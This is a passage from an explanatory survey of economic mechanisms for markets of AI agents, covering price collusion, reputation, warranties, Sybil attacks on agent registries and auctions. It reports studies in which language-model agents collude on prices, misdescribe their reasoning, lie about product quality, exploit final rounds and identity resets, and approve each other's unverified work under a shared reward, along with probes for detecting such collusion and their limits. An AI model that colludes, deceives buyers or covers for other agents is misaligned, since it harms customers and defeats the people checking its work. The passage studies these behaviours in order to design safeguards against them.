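Reading an agent's reasoning takes less effort, but it is not a reliable enough way to tell whether the agent is keeping prices high. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared what nine language models wrote with how they set prices in markets of two and three sellers. The most collusive model openly stated a goal of cooperating but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model whose account best matched its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level, so an accurate explanation is not evidence of competitive prices.

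The easiest remedy is to tell agents not to collude, which made a difference with GPT-5-mini in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. However, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) notes that in an earlier study of simulated markets, a rule against collusion was unreliable when it was only written in the prompt, but worked when it was enforced. Sellers would also have little reason to include this instruction, as with the request for honest descriptions in *Toolflation*.

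### Legal responsibility

Competition law mainly targets agreements, so it may not cover firms whose agents arrive at high prices independently. Still, in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Holding firms responsible for their agents' prices would give them a reason to test the agents before using them.

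A court would still need a way to identify an unlawful price. If it relied on high prices alone, it could punish a seller whose costs had risen or whose product had become popular. If it required proof of intent, a firm with a harmless prompt would usually escape. Fines and forfeited stakes also deter only conduct that someone can prove. A test like Tran and Yu's could provide evidence of retaliation, but it would not settle whether a firm had done anything wrong, because the firm may have matched a rival's price cut simply to keep its customers.

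The company that designs a pricing dashboard may also be responsible for high prices, and a law that applied only to sellers would not cover it. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), people chose pricing rules on a realistic seller dashboard. Default settings and nudges led them to choose rules that raised prices, even against sellers who had not received the same nudges. When reasoning models designed the rules, they chose high starting prices and copied the rival's last move, and did about as well as people given the most effective nudges.

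Legal pressure can make auditing harder. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises clients not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat it as a message to competitors. Confidential disclosure to an auditor would avoid this problem, but some designs for agent economies rely on public disclosure, which might not.

Some high prices fall outside competition law. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that one firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices across a market without collusion. A ban on collusion could not help in such cases, but market rules that reward lower prices could.

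### Collusion beyond prices

Agents can also collude to rig a vote, hide faults in each other's work or cheat at a game, and their messages may look innocent. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for detecting such collusion from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. Researchers train a simple classifier on the activations to tell colluding agents from honest ones, then combine its scores across the group. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, the method was almost perfect at spotting secret signals in a blackjack game it had not trained on, while a language model that read the players' conversation could not reliably spot them. When *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) reran the benchmark, the best methods did worse in other unfamiliar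 scenarios, catching only 17–23% of collusion at a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, and the test sets contained too few honest cases to measure that rate properly. The method also needs access to the models' internals, which a platform would not normally have for its customers' agents.

A shared reward can produce collusion even between agents whose job is to check each other. In a study from Stanford and Georgia Tech described by the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, pairs of agents could approve each other's work only after reading a complete log of it, but their messages were too short to contain one. Accurate verdicts earned points, so an agent that obeyed the rule and rejected good work got nothing. In 94% of the runs, across ten models, both agents at some point approved work without the log. Cahyono repeated the set-up with three models. After pairs began to collude, he told them the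 reward had ended, but they still approved each other's unverified work in 56–100% of rounds, depending on the model. Once they could send complete logs, they rejected 133 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. Letting the agents send complete logs therefore worked better than removing the reward.

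## Reputation, warranties and liability when selling agents can lie

Colluding sellers overcharge buyers but still deliver what they ordered. Sellers can also lie about the product. In a 1970 paper on used cars, the economist George Akerlof showed that such lies can ruin a market even for honest sellers. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), they will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then stop selling, the average quality of the cars for sale falls, and buyers lower their offers again.

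Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, put numbers on this problem of hidden quality. In their market, a good item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A bad item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. If a fraction *h* of the items advertised as good really are good, a buyer who pays $8 gains on average

12*h* + 4(1 − *h*) − 8 = 8*h* − 4 dollars.

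If more than half of the claims are false, buyers do better to ignore all of them. Then only bad items sell, and each sale creates $2 of value instead of the $8 a good item would have created.

Unlike the buyer of a lemon, who eventually finds out, the buyer of a credence good cannot tell even after paying whether the product or service was needed. A driver whose car runs again may never know whether it needed a new gearbox or a new cable. The mechanic can do too little (under-treatment), do too much (over-treatment) or bill for work that never happened (overcharging). Much of what agents might sell to one another, such as a security review of a program, is a credence good, because a client who could judge the work would often not need to buy it.

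### How large a stake must be

One remedy is to make sellers deposit a stake that they lose if they cheat. Let *g* be the extra profit from cheating instead of selling honestly, *p* the probability of detection and *S* the stake. If a seller keeps the extra profit even after detection, cheating changes its average profit by

*g* − *pS*,

which is negative only if *S* > *g*/*p*. If detection also takes away the gain, the seller earns *g* only when it escapes, and *S* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p* is enough. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a design for holding companies in a supply chain to account, gives both conditions and treats the first as the safer target. For a gain of $10, they require these stakes:

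| Chance of detection | Stake if the cheat keeps the gain | Stake if the cheat loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $11.11 | $1.11 |
| 50% | $20 | $10 |
| 10% | $100 | $90 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $990 |

When detection is rare, the stake has to be many times larger than the most a seller could gain by cheating, and honest sellers have to deposit it too. At 6% interest a year, locking up $1,000 for a month costs $5, which may be the whole profit on a small job. Mistaken inspections raise the required stake further. If inspectors catch a fraction *p* of cheats but also wrongly condemn a fraction *q* of honest sellers, the stake must exceed *g*/(*p* − *q*), where *g* is the gain from cheating. No stake works if inspectors condemn honest sellers as often as cheats.

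Better inspection can therefore deter cheating better than a bigger stake. *AgentCity* estimates that the lowest of its three tiers of checking almost never detects an agent that manipulates the timing of its work, while the middle tier detects it 67% of the time. At 67%, a stake of one and a half times the gain is enough to deter it. Five colluding sellers who share one $10 gain are easy to deter, because each risks a whole stake for $2. But colluding sellers can also cover for one another, which makes detection less likely.

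### GPT-4o sellers with and without warranties

In Lei and colleagues' experiment, ten seller agents and ten buyer agents, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds at the fixed prices above. In each round, the sellers chose what to make and what to claim about it. An honest sale earned the seller $4 for a good item and $1 for a bad one, while a bad item sold as good earned the seller $6 and cost the buyer $4. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which became public after a delay.

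In a second version of the market, sellers could offer a warranty by staking $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and receive the $8 if it was false. Lying earns $2 more than selling a good item honestly, so by the stake condition, a warranted lie earns less than honesty once buyers challenge more than 2/8 = 25% of such lies. Buyers have good reason to challenge, since a successful challenge nets them $7.

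The 25% threshold applies only to a single item. A seller's budget of $18 per round pays for nine bad items but only four good ones. If stakes do not come out of that budget, a seller who uses all of it expects to earn 9 × (6 − 8*p*) by lying and 4 × 4 by being honest, so lying is more profitable until *p* reaches about 53%.

The researchers ran each version five times. The table shows averages per run.

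| Outcome | Reputation only | Reputation and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Good items sold honestly | 216 | 365 |
| Bad items sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Warranties helped both buyers and sellers, mostly because sellers made more good items. That increase accounts for about 84% of the improvement for buyers, and the drop in false sales accounts for most of the rest. The reported profits imply that sellers earned exactly $6 on each remaining false sale, so apparently no seller lost its stake on one. Sellers may have sold those items without a warranty, or buyers may have failed to challenge them.

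The design gave reputation little chance to work. Buyers had more money than there were goods to buy, so every item sold, whatever the seller's rating. A purely profit-maximizing seller would have lied every time and never offered a warranty. GPT-4o was more honest than that, perhaps because its instructions said that better ratings might attract more buyers. Ratings might work better in a market where buyers can be choosy.

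Lei and colleagues also tested five known weaknesses of reputation systems. In every round of a reputation-only market, they asked each seller what it would do in a given situation.

| Weakness | Sellers who chose to exploit it |
|---|---|
| Cheating in the last round, when the record no longer matters | 100% |
| Dropping a bad record and returning as a new seller | 63% |
| Cheating at the start, before any ratings exist | 43% |
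| Building a good record cheaply in order to use it later | 23% |
| Cheating while ratings are delayed | 16% |

These are answers to multiple-choice questions, and some of the questions were leading. The one about returning as a new seller told agents they had many bad reviews because of past fraud, whether or not they did. But sellers also acted on some of these ideas, resetting their identities about 11 times per run. They posted an average of 132 false listings per run, almost three times as many as in the reputation-only runs above, so the amount of lying seems to vary a lot between sets of runs. People exploit the last round too. In an eBay study the researchers cite, sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left the site.

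In another test, sellers could message each other and received news of higher platform fees, a price war or an urgent debt. Warranties reduced false sales from 7.4 to zero under higher fees and from 9.6 to 1.0 under debt, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war, a drop well within the variation between runs.

### GPT-5.1 as expert and customer

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated a well-known experiment on credence goods that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had run with people in 2011. Four experts compete for four customers, and GPT-5.1 played all eight roles in the new version. Each customer has a big or a small problem with equal probability, and only the experts know which. A small treatment costs the expert $2 and fixes only small problems, while a big treatment costs $6 and fixes both. A customer who buys a treatment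 pays the expert's price and gets $10 if it works, while a customer who stays away gets $1.60.

The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the loosest, experts could choose any treatment and charge for either. Under verifiability, customers could see which treatment they received, so experts could not overcharge. Under liability, experts had to solve the problem but could still overcharge. The researchers also gave experts one of four objectives: none, their own payoff, fairness between themselves and the customer, or the highest total payoff. They ran 50 one-round markets for each of the 12 combinations, 600 in all.

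Liability was the only rule under which every customer took part, whatever the experts' objective. Experts with no stated objective, or told to maximise their own payoff, still overcharged, but they solved the customers' problems. The simulation made this rule impossible to break. A real customer would have to prove that the expert had failed, and the probability of detection would matter again.

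Verifiability should have worked almost as well. If experts charge $3 for the small treatment and $7 for the big one, they earn $1 either way, so they have no reason to choose the wrong one. Customers should look for such equal markups, but GPT-5.1 customers chose by price. Self-interested experts charged about $5 and $9, an equal markup of $3, and attracted no customers. Experts with no stated objective charged about $4 and $7, which made the small treatment more profitable whatever the problem, and attracted all the customers. Customers were wrong to trust these experts, but right to distrust the self-interested ones, who planned to cheat despite their equal markup.

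Erlei and Meub then ran 15 markets per condition, each lasting 16 rounds, to see whether experience would help. They left out liability, which had already worked. In half of the conditions, customers could recognise experts from earlier rounds, but they knew only how an expert had treated them, not how it had treated others. The next table covers the markets without verifiability. Under-treatment is the share of big problems that received the small treatment, and the highest possible total income is $24 per round.

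| Experts | Under-treatment, no reputation | Under-treatment, reputation | Income per round, no reputation | Income per round, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2011) | 73% | 64% | $14.28 | $14.36 |
| No stated objective | 100% | 87% | $14.60 | $20.18 |
| Own payoff | 100% | 100% | $15.23 | $9.75 |
| Fairness | 2% | 5% | $22.17 | $21.41 |
| Highest total payoff | 6% | 3% | $21.66 | $21.44 |

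Experts cut their prices over the first few rounds and most customers came back, but the fraud continued. Reputation made experts with no stated objective slightly more honest. With self-interested experts it made matters worse, and customers earned $0.87 per round, about half what they would have earned by staying away. Customers could see when a treatment had failed and could have avoided that expert next time, but they kept returning if the price was low. The cheapest experts therefore took most of the business. An expert with any customers had about three of the four, compared with one or two when the participants were human.

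The experts' stated objective mattered far more than reputation, but a firm may not want to deploy the most honest experts. Experts who maximised the total payoff charged so little that they lost about $1 per round. Fair experts did better under verifiability, earning more than experts with no objective. This is the most hopeful result for honest sellers, but all the experts in a market had the same objective, so the experiment could not show whether one selfish expert would drive out three fair ones.

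### Eight markets of DeepSeek-V3 agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) studies the risk of non-delivery in eight simulated barter markets. In each market, 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents each make one of three goods. An agent loses 1 point for each unit it makes and gains 3 points for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. Agents trade with seven to nine neighbours, and an agent can accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and send nothing back. Ng and Shen instructed each agent to care only about its own point total. One market had no rules beyond free communication, and each of the other seven added a single mechanism. Each market ran once, for 200 rounds, and programs that always cheat joined after rounds 50, 100 and 150, reaching 16 in total.

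| Mechanism | How it works | Total points per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both parties agree, software carries out both sides of the trade | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents see reputation scores, drop neighbours and request new ones | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | Software warns, fines and finally suspends offenders | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn one another | 1,209 |
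| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays its victim 6 points | 1,130 |
| Reputation score | Everyone sees a running average of each agent's conduct | 1,105 |
| Court | A victim pays 1 point to complain and receives 3 if it wins | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 point to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Four of the seven mechanisms did worse than communication alone. Punishment had the familiar problem that one agent must give something up to punish a cheat, while everyone shares the benefit. The court's fee and its fines for false complaints deterred agents from filing complaints, though a victim with a clear case would have gained 2 points by doing so. Contracts added so many steps that agents completed only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without them. Agents also broke 21% of the contracts that fell due.

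Occasional cheating lowered an agent's reputation score only slightly. After each trade, the new score was 90% of the old one, plus 0.1 if the agent had been honest. An agent that cheated in every tenth trade could keep its score between about 0.85 and 0.94. Scores also started at a perfect 1, so a dishonest newcomer would have looked as reliable as the best trader in the market.

Mediation prevents cheating instead of punishing it, and it was free. But mediation already led communication alone by 41 points in the first 50 rounds, before the programmed cheats arrived. If that lead had persisted, it would account for almost half of the final gap. In later runs with mediation and language-model saboteurs, totals ranged from 1,350 to 1,773, a wider spread than the gap between mediation and communication alone.

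### Comparing the three markets

None of these experiments strongly supports relying on ratings alone. GPT-4o sellers lied despite being rated, GPT-5.1 customers mostly ignored what they had learned, and the DeepSeek market with a reputation score did slightly worse than the one without. Warranties, liability and mediation did better. All three apply to the individual sale and do not depend on how customers behave later.

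The studies found different results for penalties. An $8 penalty worked well among the GPT-4o traders, while contracts and courts failed among the DeepSeek agents. A likely reason is that the penalty was easy to use, since a buyer could challenge a warranty in one step and make money by doing so. The markets also differed in what needed to be enforced. A mediator can make sure that both parties deliver, but the seller could still deliver a defective product, so mediation alone does not solve the problem of hidden quality.

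The models also behaved differently. With only ratings to restrain them, GPT-4o sellers lied about 13% of the items in the main comparison, whereas GPT-5.1 experts with no stated objective cheated almost whenever they could. The tasks differed, and the GPT-5.1 prompt told the model to find a strategy for the game, so these results do not show that the newer model is less honest. Because behavior varied this much, a fraud rate measured in one of these markets is not a reliable guide to the rate in another.

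Each study used a single model for both buyers and sellers, and none of the three models is among the strongest today. The largest contrasts deserve the most confidence, such as the effect of liability or the drop in under-treatment from 100% to 2% when a prompt asked for fairness. The ranking of the eight DeepSeek markets is much less certain because each ran only once. Mediation has some outside support from CoopEval, a benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues (2026). Six families of models played simpler games there, and mediation and contracts were the most effective mechanisms. Contracts may therefore have failed in Ng and Shen's market because its procedure for them was clumsy.

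### Records that owners can drop, copy or sell

Reputation restrains a firm partly because a firm is hard to replace. It has a registered name, a bank account and owners whom a customer can sue. But the owner of an AI agent can delete it after a fraud and start the same software under a new name, which is known as whitewashing. An owner can also copy an agent that has a good record, or switch it to a cheaper model, so that its ratings reflect the old model.

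*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats a good record as capital that an agent can either keep earning from or cash in by stealing. A better record brings in more business, which makes the record more valuable but also gives the agent more to steal. Suppose an agent earns a 5% fee on the money it handles, could steal 80% of that money and needs $100 to start again under a new name. If it handles $100 a week, stealing brings in $80, which is less than the cost of starting again. If it handles $1,000 a week, stealing brings in $800, or $650 more than honesty after subtracting the $100 and the week's $50 fee. That $650 equals 13 weeks of fees, so theft pays if the agent can rebuild its business under the new name in less time.

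A fixed stake would protect such an agent's small customers but not its large ones, so Gatta and colleagues make the stake proportional to the money handled. In the example, a stake of about 65% would remove the immediate temptation to cheat if detection were certain and tying up the money cost nothing. In practice it does cost something, and the researchers warn that this makes honest work less profitable and may affect how much effort an agent puts into quality. They suggest paying interest on stakes. They also point out that an agent with a long record may prefer to keep its name after a fraud, since one bad rating among thousands does little damage.

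ERC-8004, an open standard for listing agents on public blockchains, represents each agent as a transferable token, so a fraudster could buy an established identity along with its ratings. The standard has separate registries for identities, customer feedback and independent checks of agents' work. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the identity and feedback registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3–15%, depending on the chain, had a valid file listing at least one service.

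### Fake identities

Anyone who can easily create new identities can also use many at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. ERC-8004 forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated behavior among reviewers and flagged many reviewers as probable fakes.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as fake | Rated agents left without feedback after removing them | Cost of a fake review |
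|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

A thousand fake reviews would therefore cost $55 on Ethereum and less than $3 on Base. The flags come from patterns of behaviour, so some may be wrong, but a buyer on Base could not rely on the displayed ratings.

The most direct answer is to require every agent to have a verified owner, as the DeepMind team does. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities to endorse itself. If the registry shows that all the endorsements come from one owner, other agents can disregard them. The paper also suggests searching for clusters of accounts that behave alike, as online shops do with fake reviews. Cryptographic signatures, such as those in the Agent2Agent protocol, can help prove which key controls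 an agent, but somebody still has to check who holds the key. A determined fraudster could also register agents through several shell companies.

A registry that does not verify anyone can base ratings on payments, which cost more to fake than reviews. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million in total. Its ratings start from the sellers a buyer has already paid and follow the payments of other buyers who used the same sellers. Fake buyers who pay only one another gain nothing, however many there are, because no chain of payments leads to them from the buyer's own network. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost attackers 20% of those buyers' total spending. This was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar customers bought. However, the average transaction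 was worth only nine cents, and an attacker planning a much larger theft might be willing to pay the cost.

*AgentValve* (2026) limits losses as well as ratings. It caps the payments that can flow to a group of agents according to how much trust honest agents have extended to that group. If they have extended $200 to a group of fake identities, the group can take at most $200, however many identities it contains. The same cap applies to an honest newcomer with no connections. The newcomer could offer a stake instead, which requires no history, but its customers would then depend on someone noticing if it cheated.

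## Auctions that allocate work among agents

Even if every agent is honest, a market still needs a way to choose which one should do a job. Suppose a user offers $1.00 for a correct answer to a programming question, an automatic test checks the answer, and three agents could attempt the question.

| Agent | Chance of a correct answer | Running cost | Value of the job to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
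| A | 90% | 10¢ | 80¢ |
| B | 70% | 10¢ | 60¢ |
| C | 45% | 5¢ | 40¢ |

The job's value to each agent is the expected reward minus the cost. Agent A should get the job, but the platform doesn't know these figures, and an agent that wants work has a reason to exaggerate. In an auction, each agent bids for the job. The highest bidder pays the platform and collects the $1.00 if its answer passes, so an agent that overstates its skill pays too much for a reward it may not collect.

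### Truthful bids and shaded bids

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. The table shows agent A's expected profit for three possible bids, depending on the highest rival bid.

| A's bid | Rival bids 60¢ | Rival bids 75¢ | Rival bids 90¢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70¢ | 20¢ | 0 | 0 |
| 80¢ (true value) | 20¢ | 5¢ | 0 |
| 95¢ | 20¢ | 5¢ | −10¢ |

No bid does better for A than 80 cents in any column. The auction is therefore incentive compatible, so A can bid its true value without guessing what the others will bid.

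The drawback is that A has to trust the platform. If B bid 60 cents, a dishonest platform could claim that B bid 79 cents and keep the difference. Second-price auctions are also more vulnerable to collusion among bidders.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so it can check the price itself. But A would earn nothing by bidding its full value of 80 cents, so it shades its bid, meaning that it bids less than its value. Suppose A has one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 cents and who bids half of it. If A bids 40 cents, it wins 80% of the time and makes 40 cents when it does, an average of 32 cents. Bids of 30 or 50 cents each average 30 cents.

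If *n* bidders draw their values from the same such range, the equilibrium bid is

bid = value × (*n* − 1) / *n*.

Agent A would bid 53 cents against two rivals and 72 cents against nine. In each auction, all agents bid the same fraction of their value, so the agent with the highest value still wins.

First-price auctions still require some trust in the auctioneer. *Do Not Trust The Auctioneer* (2026) studies platforms that exaggerate rivals' bids when they report past results. Bidders who learn from these reports think the market is more competitive than it is, so they bid higher.

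### The price of anarchy

Shading can send a job to the wrong agent when bidders differ. Suppose a strong agent's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $2, and a weak agent's anything from 0 to $1. Each knows its own value and the other's range. For a value of *v* dollars, the equilibrium bids are

weak agent: (1 − √(1 − 0.75*v*²)) / (0.75*v*)

strong agent: (√(1 + 0.75*v*²) − 1) / (0.75*v*)

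If a job is worth $1.00 to the strong agent and 80 cents to the weak one, the strong agent bids 43 cents and the weak one 46 cents. The weak agent wins, so 20 cents of value is lost. The strong agent's bid was still reasonable, because its rival is usually weak enough for a low bid to win.

Giving every job to the right agent would create an average of $1.08 of welfare per job. The auction loses about 2 cents of that, so it achieves 98% of the best possible welfare. The price of anarchy is the lowest such percentage across all equilibria and all possible distributions of values, so a higher price of anarchy is better, despite the name.

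Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions*, show that a first-price auction of a single item achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum possible welfare in equilibrium, where welfare is the bidders' profits plus the platform's revenue. A simpler argument gives a bound of 50%. Suppose the agent that values a job most values it at $1.00 and considers bidding 50 cents. Either it would win and earn 50 cents, or some rival is bidding at least 50 cents. In equilibrium the agent earns at least as much as it would from this alternative, so profits and revenue together come to at least 50 cents, half the maximum. Replacing the fixed bid with a suitably chosen random one raises the bound to 63%.

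The 63% bound holds for any number of bidders, even if their values are correlated. If the values are independent, the bound rises to 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, as Jin and Lu proved in *First Price Auction Is 1 − 1/e² Efficient* (2022). Both bounds assume that bidders play an equilibrium and never bid more than their value.

### Simulated auctions among 110 models

In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (October 2026), Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research argue that markets for AI work should do much better than these worst cases. Their main reason is competition near the top. If at least two agents always value a job at a fraction *α* or more of the average best value, the bound becomes

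(1 − 1/e) + *α*/e.

With *α* = 0.5, that is 82%. The guarantee weakens if the competition sometimes fails. If, on 90% of jobs, two agents reach 90% of the average best value, the bound is about 63%. It rises to 74% with four agents and 84% with 16.

A second argument concerns whether bidders' values are independent. Models tend to succeed or fail on the same prompts, so their values are correlated, but much of this correlation may disappear once bidders have seen the prompt. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the 86.5% bound still holds approximately if the remaining correlation is weak. In their data, the prompt alone explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and adding a rival's value explained only another 5 percentage points. However, they estimated every model's value from the same neighbouring prompts, which makes the prompt look more informative than it might be in practice.

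The researchers tested the auction on EmbedLLM, a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts with scored answers from 112 language models, 110 of which they could use. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of a correct answer minus a cost based on its size. The researchers grouped the prompts by similarity into 20 clusters. For each cluster, they computed a typical approximate equilibrium and an adversarial one, in which bidders chose whichever nearly optimal bids reduced welfare the most.

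| Rule for choosing a model | Share of best possible welfare | Share in the rule's worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.2% | 8.3% |
| Best single model for all prompts | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |

The advantage of an auction is clearest in the worst clusters of prompts, where the model that is best on average can be almost useless and a specialist can outbid it.

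But the comparison favours the auction, because each bidder used its true chance of success on every prompt, while the per-cluster rule used only the prompt's cluster. Real agents would have to estimate their chances, and an overconfident one could win jobs it does badly. The resulting losses should eventually discipline it, but its early customers would still get poor answers. The simulation also computed the bids, rather than having language models choose them.

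The auction did worst when one good model had no serious rival. In a market of one generalist and three weak niche models, the winner shaded its bid by 29% and the adversarial equilibrium lost 5.1% of welfare. In a similar market with two generalists and two niche models, the loss was 0.8%. A platform can add competition by entering its own model, which bids its true value. It can also exclude weak models before the auction, but strict exclusion can remove specialists that are better on particular prompts. For this reason, welfare fell to about 91% when only the best model for each cluster could bid.

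### How language models actually bid

Whether these results carry over depends on how real agents bid. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran auctions with three copies of the same model and compared their bids with the theoretical bids. They reconstructed the human figures from published experiments. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

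| Bidders | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The older large models did not bid far enough below their value in first-price auctions. In second-price auctions, where they should have bid their full value, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too low. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found the likely reason in the short plans that models wrote before bidding. GPT-4o used much the same strategy in both types of auction, bidding on average 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price ones. One of its second-price plans began, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win."

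Four older models underbid less on average in an ascending auction, where the price rises step by step and each bidder only decides whether to stay in or leave. For items worth up to $49, their average underbid was about $0.50, compared with $2.67 in the equivalent sealed-bid second-price auction. Briefly explaining in the sealed-bid rules that a bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95.

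Newer models hardly needed this help. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of 3 cents under the standard rules. But when Zhu, Shah and Parkes described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many cases it had correctly derived the formula for a first-price auction, but the auction was not first-price. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected. A platform therefore needs to test the wording of its rules as well as the rules themselves.

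Errors matter less for welfare if all bidders make the same ones. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), the winning bid was truthful in all 30 trials with one Llama model and in only one of 30 with another, yet the right bidder won every time. A market that mixes models is riskier. Suppose an agent that values a job at 80 cents follows the three-bidder formula and bids 53 cents, while one that values it at 70 cents bids 82% of its value, as GPT-4o does. The second agent wins with a bid of 57 cents, although it values the job less. Shah and colleagues did not mix models within an auction, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

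Other evidence suggests that good reasoning doesn't always lead to good bids. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found that small reasoning models in a first-price auction sometimes passed over the best bid even when their written calculations ranked it first. The correlation between bids also depends on the prompt. *Beyond Independent Values* (2026) reports an advertising experiment in which the correlation was 0.78 when agents judged a conversation and 0.06 when their prompts told them to calculate. The independence that Trivedi and colleagues hope for may therefore depend partly on how people instruct their agents.

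### Auctions after equal budgets

An efficient auction gives resources to whoever is willing to pay the most for them, which favours people with more money. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues propose equal budgets of agent currency, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In his view, an auction's result is fair if nobody would prefer another person's resources and leftover money to their own, a condition he calls the "envy test". People may end up with very different things, but because they started with equal budgets, the differences reflect what they wanted.

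An auction's format can determine whether one bidder envies another. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 tokens each, and a priority slot in a computing queue is worth 80 tokens to Ana and 70 to Ben. In a second-price auction with truthful bids, Ana wins and pays 70, which leaves her with the slot and 30 tokens. Ben values that combination at 100, the same as the 100 tokens he kept, so he doesn't envy her. In a first-price auction, Ana's agent might bid only 60 to try to pay less, while Ben's bids 61 and wins. Ben then has the slot and 39 tokens. Ana values that combination at 119, more than her own 100 tokens, so she envies him.

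Tomašev and colleagues raise two further problems. People without agents, or who don't want to use them, can't influence the auction, so some other mechanism would have to represent them. Making an auction fairer can also reduce total welfare, and economists call the size of this loss the price of fairness. For example, equal budgets might prevent a medical laboratory from buying enough computing power for a project that would benefit everyone. People disagree about what is fair, so no auction format can determine how large a loss is acceptable.

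### Actions the designer did not foresee

A more basic objection is that mechanism design assumes the designer knows what the participants can do and want. The auctions above assume that an agent can only submit a number and cares only about its profit from the job. A real agent might write an answer that passes the test but doesn't work, or take money from an outsider.

Suppose an advertiser pays agent B 30 cents to mention a product in its answer. The job is now worth 90 cents to B, so it outbids A. A second-price auction is still incentive compatible, because B does best by bidding exactly 90 cents, but the user gets the worse agent and an advertisement. Trivedi and colleagues assume there are no such side payments, which they say would need separate analysis.

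Robust mechanism design tries to avoid some of these assumptions by looking for the rule with the best worst case, given what the designer knows. In its best-known result, the economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that a principal who knows some but not all of an agent's possible actions can get the best guarantee by paying the agent a fixed share of the output, as *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains.

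For example, suppose the principal knows that the agent can produce $100 of output at a cost of $10, and offers it 40% of the output. The agent can earn $30 with this method. It will switch to a method the principal doesn't know about only if that pays at least as much, which requires an output of at least $75. The principal keeps 60%, so it gets at least $45 whichever method the agent uses. By contrast, a flat payment of $40 for any output above $50 is easy to exploit. An agent with a free way to produce $51 would earn $40 and leave the principal $11.

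According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), Carroll's theorem assumes that both parties care only about average payoffs and that the agent's pay cannot fall below zero. It also assumes that the agent has no action, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. This assumption is a more serious problem for AI, according to *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. An agent that destroys $1 million of data would forfeit its share but not bear the $1 million loss. The institute therefore lists as an open problem how to find the best mechanism when reducing the chance of such harm also makes the AI less useful.

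Small mistakes by agents are another difficulty. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) warns that a principal can lose a lot when an agent's choice is only slightly worse than its best option. If careful work earns an agent just one cent more than careless work, an agent that misjudges its profit by two cents may choose the careless option. A larger margin makes this less likely but costs the principal more on every job. This work is mostly theoretical so far. The *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* section of the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 funding call asks for mechanism design tools that work with frontier models in complex settings.

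### Efficient allocation of harmful work

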